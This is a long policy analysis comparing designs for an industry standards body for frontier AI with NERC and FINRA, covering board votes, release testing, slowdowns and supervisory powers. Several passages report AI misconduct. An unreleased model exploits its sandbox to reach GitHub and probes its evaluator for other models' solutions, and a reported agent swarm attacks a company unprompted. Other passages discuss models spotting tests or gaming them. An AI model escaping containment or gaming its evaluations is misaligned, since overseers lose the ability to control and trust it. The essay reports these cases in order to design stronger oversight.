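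The number of segments therefore matters as much as their weights, and electricity companies dispute both. APPA and TAPS (2025), two groups representing public power utilities and other users of the transmission network, objected to a NERC draft that would have put nearly all industry voters into three segments. They argued that utilities that depend on other companies' power lines needed a separate vote. In Texas, the grid operator was the only member of its segment, so the regional body gave it a quarter of a vote, compared with the tenth it would have had under NERC's formula.

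The table also includes a test in which the developers with 25, 5 and 4 per cent of the compute vote as a bloc because of shareholdings or contracts.

| How votes count | Who can pass a rule | Who can block it | Effect of the bloc voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| By compute, with a 67 per cent quota | The largest three developers | Any group with more than 33 per cent | It blocks the rule with 34 per cent |
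| One vote each, with six of eight needed | Any six developers | Any three developers | It blocks the rule |
| NERC-style, with four other full segments | Developers need support from other segments | Developers need allies in other segments | If the other five developers vote yes, the approval needed elsewhere rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent |

### The board

Thomas had planned to give each member company a board seat. Between April and July, he switched to a smaller number of elected industry governors, and he now wants independent governors to outnumber them by two or three.

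Electing governors keeps the board smaller than giving every developer a seat. If eight developers each had a seat, the board would need ten independents to outnumber them by two, or 18 people in all. With twelve developers, it would need 26 people. Elections also make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly helps itself, because the company has to win support from other members. Thomas accepts that the founding developers may insist on their own seats at first, but the law would require elections once membership passed a set number.

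He does not say how the elections would work. Suppose there are five industry seats and each of the eight developers can vote for five candidates. Five allied developers could then win every seat. If each developer had only one vote, any two could guarantee themselves a seat by backing the same candidate. Giving each developer one vote seems better for a body with so few members, and FINRA's reported division of seats by size could serve a similar purpose.

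An independent majority of three is noticeably safer than a majority of two. Suppose the board decides by simple majority and everyone votes. With five industry governors and seven independents, a united industry side needs two independents to pass a rule, but only one to block it with a 6–6 tie. With eight independents, industry needs two of them to do either.

Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independents. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates to the full board, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a new president could not replace them all.

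The first independents would have no sitting colleagues to approve them, so Thomas would have Congress either name them in the law or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. This committee would have a lot of influence, because the people it chose would help choose their successors.

This plan has a serious gap because the industry governors could gain a majority by refusing to approve new independents. The independents' seats would become vacant as their terms ended, while the developers kept electing their own governors. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, three vacant independent seats would give industry a five-to-four majority. Congress could prevent this by keeping each independent in office until a successor takes office, or by letting the supervisor fill a seat that has been vacant for, say, 90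 days.

Requiring industry's consent could also keep out capable candidates who have criticised the developers. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the companies respect, but a company can respect someone and still prefer a milder critic. A politically motivated supervisor could likewise use its veto to reject candidates until it got one it liked, so the law should at least require it to publish its reasons.

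Hassabis wants a more academic board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he proposes an independent majority that includes winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have representatives. Hassabis gives no voting rule in his own essay. Fortune (2026) also assumes that AI companies would have seats.

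| Design | Industry seats | Other seats | How independents get their seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One for each member company | Independent directors, number not given | Appointment, with the supervisor's approval |
| Thomas, July | Elected by the member developers | Independents, with a majority of two or three | Majority support from both groups, subject to the supervisor's veto |
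| Hassabis | Some, according to Axios | An independent majority of experts, with government and open-source representatives | Not stated |

Thomas doubts that eminent scientists are the right people for the board. Technical staff would draft the rules and separate enforcement staff would run tests and audits, leaving the board to approve rules and settle disputes. He thinks the board's work calls for judgement, political skill and experience of challenging powerful companies, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor.

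He is probably right about most of the seats. But a board also has to notice when its staff or a developer draws the wrong conclusion from a test, so it needs at least a few members who can read the results themselves. A minority of technical experts would be enough. The prizewinners could also advise the board without voting.

### Shareholdings and cloud contracts

Some frontier developers could vote together without an agreement because they have financial ties. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. All three investors also rent out computing power. An investor may not want a rule that lowers the value of its stake, and a developer may hesitate to vote against the company that supplies its computing power.

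Thomas sees independent governors as a primary defence against such blocs. They help on the board but not in a direct vote among developers, where three connected companies out of eight could block every rule.

The energy industry has dealt with a similar problem for years. When FERC (2006) reviewed NERC's founding rules, one dispute was over whether affiliated companies could fill a segment of NERC's members' committee. The procedures of the North American Energy Standards Board, another private standards body, prohibit any two board members elected from the same segment from coming from the same company or its affiliates.

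But NAESB also lets one company join several segments, if it qualifies for each, pays the dues and sends different staff. McQuade and Booe explain in *NAESB Participation and Voting Procedures Review* that a company operating at several stages of the energy business may, under certain conditions, cast more than one vote on the same motion. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake, because Google could vote as a developer, a cloud provider and a business user, with influence in three of the five segments in the example.

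An AI body should therefore give each corporate group one vote in one segment. It could treat two companies as a single group if one owned more than a set share of the other, perhaps 10 per cent. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but members would know in advance whether they counted as one group.

Cloud contracts are harder to handle because many developers rent computing power. If the body treated every supplier and its customers as affiliates, it might have only two or three separate voters left. A more practical rule would make members disclose large contracts to the supervisor and bar a supplier's governor from voting on a case about a major customer. A customer could still quietly follow its supplier when voting on general rules, but the supervisor could look for a pattern in their votes.

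Under another NAESB rule, if someone challenges a member's place in a segment, 67 per cent of the segment can vote to bar that member. This would be dangerous in a small body, because six out of eight developers could exclude a rival. The supervisor should decide such challenges instead.

### How independent can the independents be?

A governor may have no business ties to developers and still depend on them for information. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently decide whether outsiders can examine their models, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A board with only that kind of access would mostly learn what the developers chose to tell it. Its independent majority could vote down a proposal but would struggle to find out what the proposal left out.

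Thomas would give the board its own well-paid staff. He would also require each developer to appoint safety officers, who would together form a standing committee with direct access to the board. The committee would be modeled on NERC's technical committee, where industry experts can raise new risks with the trustees. The industry body could license officers who sign off on safety tests. A license would make them personally accountable and give them a qualification they could take to another employer.

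That last feature helps because an officer who can easily find another job has less to fear from reporting a problem. But developers would still pay these officers and could dismiss them. The board would also need legal protection for whistleblowers, which Thomas included in his April plan, and a right to inspect models without the developer's permission.

Careers create a less obvious dependence on the industry. People who understand frontier AI have often worked for a frontier developer or might like to, and several Turing Award winners known for their work on AI have worked for Google or Meta. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a concern at FINRA about "composition drift", in which public governors' changing conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities. Checking for conflicts only at appointment would miss this, so governors should have to declare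 new interests every year.

Electricity bodies draw on a similar circle of people. PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, reported in May that its members had elected two new board members. One had recently retired from a senior job at an Oregon utility. The other was NERC's former general counsel, who had earlier worked for a large energy company. Their careers presumably gave them a good knowledge of the industry, but also friends and former colleagues in it.

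PJM's nominating committee has one representative from each of five industry sectors and three board members, one of whom chairs it without voting, so industry has five of the seven votes. Thomas's committee would be stricter, with a majority of independent members. This makes sense because a dozen frontier developers could agree on a candidate who favors them more easily than PJM's five sectors can.

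Barring governors from working for a member for two or three years after they leave the board would also help. The ban would deter some candidates, so the body would have to pay governors well. California's legislature was unwilling to keep a similar 12-month ban for AI auditors, and developers might resist one for governors too.

### Should companies that use AI have a seat?

Businesses that buy AI also want to help write the rules. The Treasury plan reported in July would have given finance companies a larger role in safety standards. Banks have good reason to ask for this. Criminals may use AI to attack them, and banks know more than developers do about what a failure would cost their customers.

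NERC already gives large and small electricity customers separate voting segments and representatives on the technical committee. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the board appointed a Google employee to one of the large customers' seats for 2026 to 2028. An official from the New Jersey Division of Rate Counsel, a public office that represents people who pay utility bills, holds a seat for small customers.

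AI users would be useful on a technical committee and could reasonably form a voting segment, but they would not reliably represent the public. A bank may want both strong protection against hacking and a more capable model as soon as possible. But it has little special reason to worry about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because it would bear only a small part of the harm.

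Major users should usually count as industry governors on the board. FINRA's test for a public governor would seem to rule out an executive of a bank that spends heavily on a developer's models. If such people took independent seats, a board could have a formally independent majority even though most of its members wanted fast releases. One of the five industry seats in the earlier example could go to a user.

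Ordinary consumers are harder to include. In one of NERC's hypothetical ballots, none of the ten small customers in the pool votes, so their segment is left out of the count. An AI body could face the same problem, since few consumer groups have staff to study test standards. Paying a public advocate to take part, as New Jersey does for electricity, would be more useful than creating a consumer segment and hoping its members vote.

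### Deadlock

A two-thirds requirement can delay a rule for years, as NERC's ballots show. In November 2020, NERC published a report recommending changes after a disturbance in California in which large amounts of solar power dropped off the grid. A standard requiring companies to report such events won only 32 per cent approval in its first ballot, in September 2023. It did not reach NERC's board for adoption until June 2026, more than five and a half years after the report.

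Another standard did little better, with 26 per cent support in January 2023 and 44 per cent that July, according to Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. NERC did not file the standard with its supervisor until November 2025, according to FERC (2026). Frontier developers would release many models in the time these two standards took, though the repeated drafts may have produced better rules and some of the delay had other causes.

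NERC's members can also agree quickly. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records 88 per cent support in July for a revised standard on how solar and wind plants ride through disturbances, although the Council voted no. In October, members approved standards for data centres and other large computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that these standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

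NERC could respond to the same danger faster by issuing an alert, which did not need a members' ballot. It had studied sudden disconnections of computing sites from the grid since 2022, and in April 2026 its board approved an alert that set out essential actions for grid companies and asked them to report on their progress. An AI board could use a similar power to warn developers about a newly discovered weakness while members were still debating a permanent standard.

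NERC is changing how it writes standards. FERC approved an earlier attempt to streamline the process in November 2023 (Mann, 2023, *FERC Approves NERC Standards Process Changes*). Little more than a year later, NERC set up a task force to redesign the process. Its board accepted the task force's plan in February 2026, and Texas RE listed a ballot on the revised rules for 16 to 26 October. NAESB (2026) describes 2026 and 2027 as transition years, so the older voting rules still matter.

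Earl Shockley, a consultant to electricity companies, describes the new process in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*. NERC's staff would write the first draft, and members would comment on it and take part in non-binding polls. Members who had commented could then vote in a single 30-day ballot. Approval would still require two-thirds of the vote. If the proposal failed, they could vote on it only once more. NERC hopes to complete a standard in 12 to 18 months.

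Curry, in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, says utilities fear losing influence as segments merge, and expects the new ballot pool to have around 24 members. Shockley, however, describes a much more open pool.

Shockley also worries about who controls the first draft. NERC's staff would use AI tools to write it, and experts who review a finished text tend to react to what is already there. An AI standards body would have a more awkward problem, because the best drafting tool might come from one of its members. The staff should at least publish their sources and instructions, and not use a company's model to draft rules about that company.

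Even 12 to 18 months is slow for frontier AI. It would be better if the board voted on the rules and the developers' ballot were advisory. If six of eight developers opposed a test, the board would have good reason to reconsider it, but three could not block it. The board should publish the votes and the developers' reasons, so outsiders could see whether opposition reflected technical doubts or came from companies the test would inconvenience.

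The one good argument for keeping a binding two-thirds vote is that it protects existing rules. Three cautious developers could stop the other five from weakening a strict test. But the body will start with few rules, and at that stage the requirement will mostly help companies that want none. The board could adopt new rules by simple majority and require a larger majority to relax them, with an exception for tests that no longer work.

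Members also vote less freely when there are so few of them. A broker can oppose a rule at FINRA without most of its 3,000 competitors noticing, but in a group of eight developers, everyone will soon know how each one voted, even in a secret ballot. Companies could trade favors or retaliate, and a small developer might support a rule it disliked to keep a cloud supplier happy. Independent governors are less exposed to this pressure, which is another reason to let them decide.

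### Votes about a single company

Conflicts of interest are most serious when the board decides whether a developer has broken a rule. Under Thomas's plan, a developer that lost a formal hearing could appeal to the board. One of the developer's executives might be an industry governor, and the other industry governors might work for rivals that would gain customers if the appeal failed. Thomas provides no rule for such conflicts, and barring only the developer's executive would still leave its rivals voting on the appeal.

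The simplest answer is to let only the independents vote on cases. On the board of twelve, that leaves seven voters, so four votes would decide a case. Industry governors could still explain technical points in writing, and the accused developer could respond. Developers would lose some control, but their competitors could not vote to punish them.

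## How would a delegated rule on releasing a model work in practice?

Many cases before such a board would involve a developer that wants to release a model and testers who think it should wait. Suppose a company called Alder plans to release a frontier model, Heron, on 1 June. The proposals from Demis Hassabis, Google and Dario Amodei would each put Heron through a different procedure. None describes every step, so the example fills some gaps.

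### From notice to appeal

Under Hassabis's plan, Alder would share Heron with the standards body up to 30 days before release, so from 2 May at the earliest, though it could decline during the voluntary stage. Under Google's plan, Alder would at first attest to the industry body, the FARO, that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied suitable standards for testing and reducing risk, but would not have to share the model with it. Separately, Google wants developers to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security.

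Amodei's proposed agency would now start its work much earlier. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concentrated on tests that could stop a release. By the end of November he also wanted developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air commentary that lists his principles. Under that rule, Alder would have assessed Heron months before May.

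Testing begins on 2 May. Hassabis wants the standards body to work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests of cyber and biological dangers. In other tests, Heron would carry out tasks on its own, and testers would look for deception or attempts to get round its safeguards. Amodei's list is similar but adds automated AI research, because it could speed up the other dangers. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run his tests.

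The first stage of Google's plan requires the yearly audit of procedure but no outside test of Heron for the FARO. If the audit took place every January, the auditor would get to Heron about seven months after its release.

Suppose testers make 100 separate attempts to get detailed help with a dangerous biological procedure from Heron with its safeguards on. The limit is five successes, and they get eight. Hassabis would have the standards body write the assessment, so that body would presumably choose the limit too. Google would leave the limit to the FARO once it had adopted standards. In Amodei's November plan, a government agency would decide which abilities require more protection and what that protection must achieve.

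Alder now has to reduce the risk. It could train Heron to refuse more of these requests, add a filter that checks the answers, or offer the biological abilities only to verified researchers. It makes sense for Alder to choose the remedy and for the testers to judge the result, because testers who designed the remedy would be judging their own work. Under Google's plan, a developer could respond to an auditor's findings and propose corrections before the report became final. The report would go only to the FARO, which protects sensitive details but means customers might never learn about the problem.

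To keep a dangerous model from passing by luck, the testers should make many attempts and retest only after the developer has changed something. If Heron really gives dangerous help in 8 per cent of attempts, it still has about an 18 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 attempts. If Alder could take that test three times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.82³, or about 45 per cent. With 1,000 attempts and a limit of 50, the chance of passing a single test by luck falls below one in a thousand.

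The 30 days may also run out before the retest is finished. If the first tests take 15 days and Alder's repairs take ten, the testers have five days left for the retest. Hassabis does not say what happens after 30 days. The clock could stop during repairs, so that a slow repair would not force the testers to hurry.

Suppose Heron fails again. Under Hassabis's plan, Alder could still release it during the voluntary stage, but could not release it on the American market during the mandatory stage. Google's proposal would have the FARO enforce standards and verify safety practices before a launch, but does not expressly let it block the launch. Under Amodei's plan, the testers would report to the government, which would decide whether to block the release and could also reverse it later.

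Neither Hassabis nor Google mentions an appeal. Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and his November plan includes a defined administrative process. Alder would need a quick process, since a rival could release a better model while Alder waited.

If Heron passes, Alder can release it, but under Hassabis's plan Alder must keep working with the standards body on any critical weakness that emerges later. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei would not let compliance protect a developer from lawsuits.

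| Step | Hassabis | Google | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer shares the model up to 30 days before release | Developer attests that it followed its framework | Developer assesses risks before training or internal use |
| Testing | Standards body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Yearly audit of procedure; independent auditors test substance later | Government agency or licensed private testers |
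| Setting the limit | Standards body | Developer's own framework, then the FARO | Government agency |
| Refusal | None at first; later a failed test bars the model from the American market | No express power | Government |
| Appeal | Not stated | Not stated | A defined administrative process, without details |

### What a test can miss

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the science of testing frontier models is not settled, and that results often come without a statement of their uncertainty. For example, eight successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 4 to 15 per cent. A report that gave only the 8 per cent figure would make Heron's failure look more certain than it was.

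A developer can also train a model to pass the specific test. If Alder knows the questions, it can train Heron to refuse them, but Heron may still answer the same questions when they are reworded. This could happen even if nobody intends to cheat, because engineers tend to work on the failures they can see. Hassabis proposes that the tests at first be developed in consultation with developers, which makes the problem worse, and that the body write its own secret tests only later.

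Secret tests have problems too. If Heron runs on Alder's computers, Alder may be able to read the questions as the testers ask them, so a secret test might be usable only once. The body could run the model on its own computers instead, but it would then hold unreleased models from every leading developer. The Council expects a body with that access to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Secrecy also makes an appeal harder, because Alder cannot dispute a question it has never seen. A few independent experts with security clearances could examine the questions on Alder's behalf.

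Changing a test often makes it harder to learn but also harder to apply fairly. If the body updated the test every quarter, reviews took 30 days, and submissions came evenly through the year, about a third of reviews would overlap with an update. The body could use the version in force when the developer submitted its model, unless a new test dealt with a serious danger. It would also have to decide whether models already on sale must pass the new version.

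A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Tests for deception are especially weak, since a model that deceived the testers would pass. Hassabis wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, which might show whether a model had recognised the test. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Readable reasoning may therefore be least useful for the most capable models, which are also the ones that most need checking.

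*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes two incidents from internal tests of an unreleased OpenAI model. In one, the model received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, so that it could post the result on GitHub. In the other, it looked for a way into the software evaluating it, to see other models' private solutions. OpenAI concluded that its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of long tasks, in which a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something malicious. The incidents show that a test of short answers can miss what a model will do over several hours, and that a model may interfere with the test itself, though neither shows a model pretending to be safe.

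Other abilities appear only after release. Customers will connect Heron to new tools, and other companies will write software that lets it work for longer without help. The Council points out that a certificate based on tests at one point in time is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. Google would require a new attestation only for a "materially new" model, but does not define the phrase. It would be better to list the changes that require a new test, such as access to new tools or much longer periods of independent work. OpenAI's own remedy included continuous monitoring after release and ways to interrupt a model. A power to reverse the release would help too, though not with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

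A release test also comes too late to cover internal use, since Alder might have used Heron to write much of its software before 2 May. Amodei's November plan would let the government block internal use and even training, on the grounds that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen like a released one.

He would also place outside evaluators inside each developer, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and give them the same kind of access as employees. They could follow a model through training instead of seeing it for 30 days at the end. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law would have to say which records and systems the evaluators could see, or each developer would decide.

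### Who can refuse a release?

Axios found that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree on who should make the final decision. An industry body might only advise, so Alder could release Heron on 1 June despite its objections. It might certify, reporting whether Heron had met the standard and leaving a law or an agency to determine what followed. Or it might block the release on its own authority, as Hassabis's mandatory stage seems to allow.

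The case for a private veto is that the people who ran the tests understand them best and can act quickly. An agency without its own experts would probably copy their conclusion, so requiring its approval would mostly add delay. The case against it is that Alder's competitors help fund the body and may have people on its board, and voters cannot remove anyone on the board. People also expect a government to answer for a decision to block a product nationwide, and American constitutional law may require a government agency to make that decision.

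Amodei would let private organisations test a model, but only the government could block its release, and only for the dangers on his list. This limit gives companies some protection from a hostile president. An official could still exaggerate a cyber risk, but a company could ask a court to compare the official's reasons with the test results.

An industry-funded body may also approve a model that it should have refused. Alder would appeal only against a refusal, so the supervisor needs the power to review approvals on its own initiative, and enough staff to notice the ones that look wrong. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom Kahn quotes, thinks such conflicts of interest make self-regulation unworkable, and reviewing only refusals would do little to address them.

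The most workable arrangement is probably for the industry body to certify models and have the power to delay a release briefly. If Heron failed, the body could hold it back for, say, 14 days while the supervisor decided whether to refuse it. The law would have to specify what happens if the supervisor misses the deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for a testing agency would let the developer release the model after a missed deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but a dangerous model could be released because an office was short of staff. For a model that has failed a test of catastrophic risk, the delay should continue until the supervisor decides, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

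Even a firm refusal would have limited effect because, as Kahn notes, a rule about access to the American market would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

### From voluntary to mandatory

All this assumes that the tests become compulsory. Hassabis would make them so once the assessment had proved effective and robust, but he sets no date and does not say who would judge whether it had. If the industry body decided, its members could keep the tests voluntary for years by continuing to find faults in them. Yoshua Bengio, who directs the safety research group LawZero, understands the practical argument for a voluntary start, but Kahn reports that he insists on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies have met the standards.

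A law could make the tests compulsory on a fixed date, perhaps 18 months after the body opened, unless the supervisor published reasons for a delay. Developers would have a reason to improve the tests during the voluntary stage, because they would soon have to pass them. The date might arrive before the tests were reliable, so the supervisor could make them compulsory one at a time, starting with those that gave consistent results.

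### Slowing every developer at once

A safety test determines whether one developer may release one model. Under a coordinated slowdown, Alder might have to stop or delay work on Heron's successor even if Heron passed every test, because the industry as a whole was moving too fast. Hassabis says the standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would deem it necessary, how long the slowdown would last or who could end it.

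Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two of safety work would now greatly reduce the risk, though he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

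Amodei wants to slow AI progress without halting it. He proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because antitrust law may forbid some agreements. In his essay, he also calls for talks with authoritarian governments. He thinks companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation is pending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

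In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for a law. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. A developer that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.

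The effect of the wait would depend on how fast developers build new models. Suppose each generation takes 120 days, and work on the next begins as soon as the last is ready. If all work stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 50 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with an older model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would add at most 12 per cent in this example.

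Under another of Amodei's principles, a qualified agency would set levels of model ability and the safeguards required at each. Hot Air reports that he suggests CAISI for this role, and that it could block a developer from training or using a model that crossed a level without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. In September Amodei also considered limits on the computing power used for research, but he now prefers levels of ability because they reward developers for making models safer.

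This choice would make the slowdown resemble a series of safety tests. Each developer would stop when it reached a given level and start again when its safeguards were good enough, so a careful company could continue while a careless one waited. It would also be easier to end than a general slowdown, because each company would know what it had to do to resume. But it would not slow the industry if every developer met the requirements quickly, and some of the dangers Amodei describes come from the industry's combined speed.

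On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text.

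Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The figures also miss improvements that come from longer reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits.

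| Proposal | What would slow down | What would trigger it | Who or what could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Development at the frontier companies | A serious enough situation, with no measure given | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | The end of the 60 to 90 days, unless the agency had lengthened it |
| Amodei's levels of ability | Training and use of the model concerned | Crossing a level without the required safeguards | The agency, once the developer had the safeguards |
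| OpenAI | Work on models beyond a set limit | Reaching the limit without enough safeguards | Not stated |

Elon Musk favors a looser version. He expects research to continue at the same speed but thinks companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders could easily check a slowdown in releases, since they can see what is on sale. But developers would still use their strongest models internally, which is how OpenAI was using its model when it got out of its sandbox. A slowdown in training would address more of the danger, but checking it would require evaluators inside every company.

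So far, each company that has slowed down has decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, stopping training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI complained that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult.

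Competition would make a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain as well as to start. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a speed limit that a company could set for itself, with an exception if keeping to it would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If every developer had this exception, one defector could free all the others from the limit. An agency could instead investigate the defector while the limit stayed in force for everyone else.

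The agency should also decide when a slowdown begins and ends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all and observes that Amodei's company was ahead when he asked everyone to slow down. Developers that are ahead might want a slowdown to last, while those behind might want it to end early. The standards body could advise on whether the safety work had succeeded, but its members have too much at stake to vote on that question. A slowdown order should expire after a few months unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons, so that nobody can prolong it by failing to act.

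Governments may not want this power. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the September proposal and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Some American legislators think the proposal asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that even a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. His plan depends on an agency being able to tell when developers' safeguards are good enough for them to resume, whereas a permanent ban would not let them resume whatever the safety tests showed.

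## What can the government do when the body fails or a developer disobeys?

If the industry body writes no rule on releases or slowdowns, or writes one too weak to reduce the danger, the government needs power over the body's rules. Someone also needs power over developers who break a good rule. American law already deals with both problems in electricity and securities, though the government supervisors in the two industries have different powers.

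### Approving, returning and replacing rules

The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o* lets the electricity regulator, FERC, approve a NERC standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. An AI law could sensibly copy that exception, because the developers who know most about a test may also gain if the test hurts a rival. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the whole standard back to NERC. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself.

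FERC recently used its power to order a standard. Its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, gave NERC until 31 December to file standards for connecting data centres and other large computing sites to the grid. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. NERC's members approved standards in October, three months after the order, whereas the earlier standard on reporting disturbances took more than five years. The order does not fully explain the speed, since NERC had started work in March and agreed that the matter was urgent.

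Orders work less well when the body resists. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the Energy Law Journal, describes how FERC at one time found that NERC had failed to carry out some of its directives and was too slow with others. This was partly because NERC's procedure for developing standards conflicted with its duty to submit what FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to propose a change to the procedure, and that September it refused to reconsider or postpone the instruction (*Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request*, 2010). An AI supervisor would need similar power over the body's procedures. Otherwise, under a two-thirds voting rule, three of eight developers could block a standard the supervisor had ordered.

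The SEC can go further and cancel, add to or delete from an SRO's rules itself, under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. It must first publish the new text and its reasons, and let people object in writing and in person. The amended text then counts as the SRO's own rule, so the SRO must enforce it.

The SEC's power to add to stock exchanges' rules is limited. In *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a rule on shareholders' voting rights that the SEC had written into those rules. The court found that securities law did not extend to this part of corporate governance, which the states traditionally regulated. A developer could make a similar argument if an AI supervisor used a law on catastrophic risks to write rules about copyright.

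Under securities law, the SEC has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to approve a proposed rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, which may last until 240 days after the proposal's publication. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule takes effect. If an AI law worked the same way, an industry body could get a weak rule through because its supervisor was short of staff. It would be safer to treat silence as approval only when a rule makes a test stricter.

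The SEC must also approve any rule that is consistent with the securities statute. If an AI statute worked the same way and required only that developers test their models, the supervisor might well have to approve a weak test. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify what the tests must achieve or give the supervisor a broader standard like FERC's.

Thomas would combine the two supervisors' powers. His supervisor could request a rule on a given topic, with a deadline set by statute, and impose its own rule if the SRO's response was inadequate. He worries that a politicised supervisor might use these powers to take over the drafting, so he would let it edit rules only on subjects within the SRO's remit. It would also have to invite public comment on its requests and give reasons for its decisions, and disputes would go to court.

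| Power | FERC over NERC | SEC over an SRO | Thomas's supervisor over an AI SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a rule | Yes | Yes, but a missed deadline counts as approval | Yes |
| Order the body to propose a rule | Yes, with a deadline | No express power in the section on SRO rules | Yes, with a deadline set by statute |
| Write the rule itself | No | Yes | Yes, if the body's response is inadequate |

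### When would the threat work?

Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure will write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. Industry would rather draft its own rules than have officials do it, so the SRO should keep working if its members believe the supervisor will act when the SRO doesn't. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) recalls that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", but hoped officials would never have to use it.

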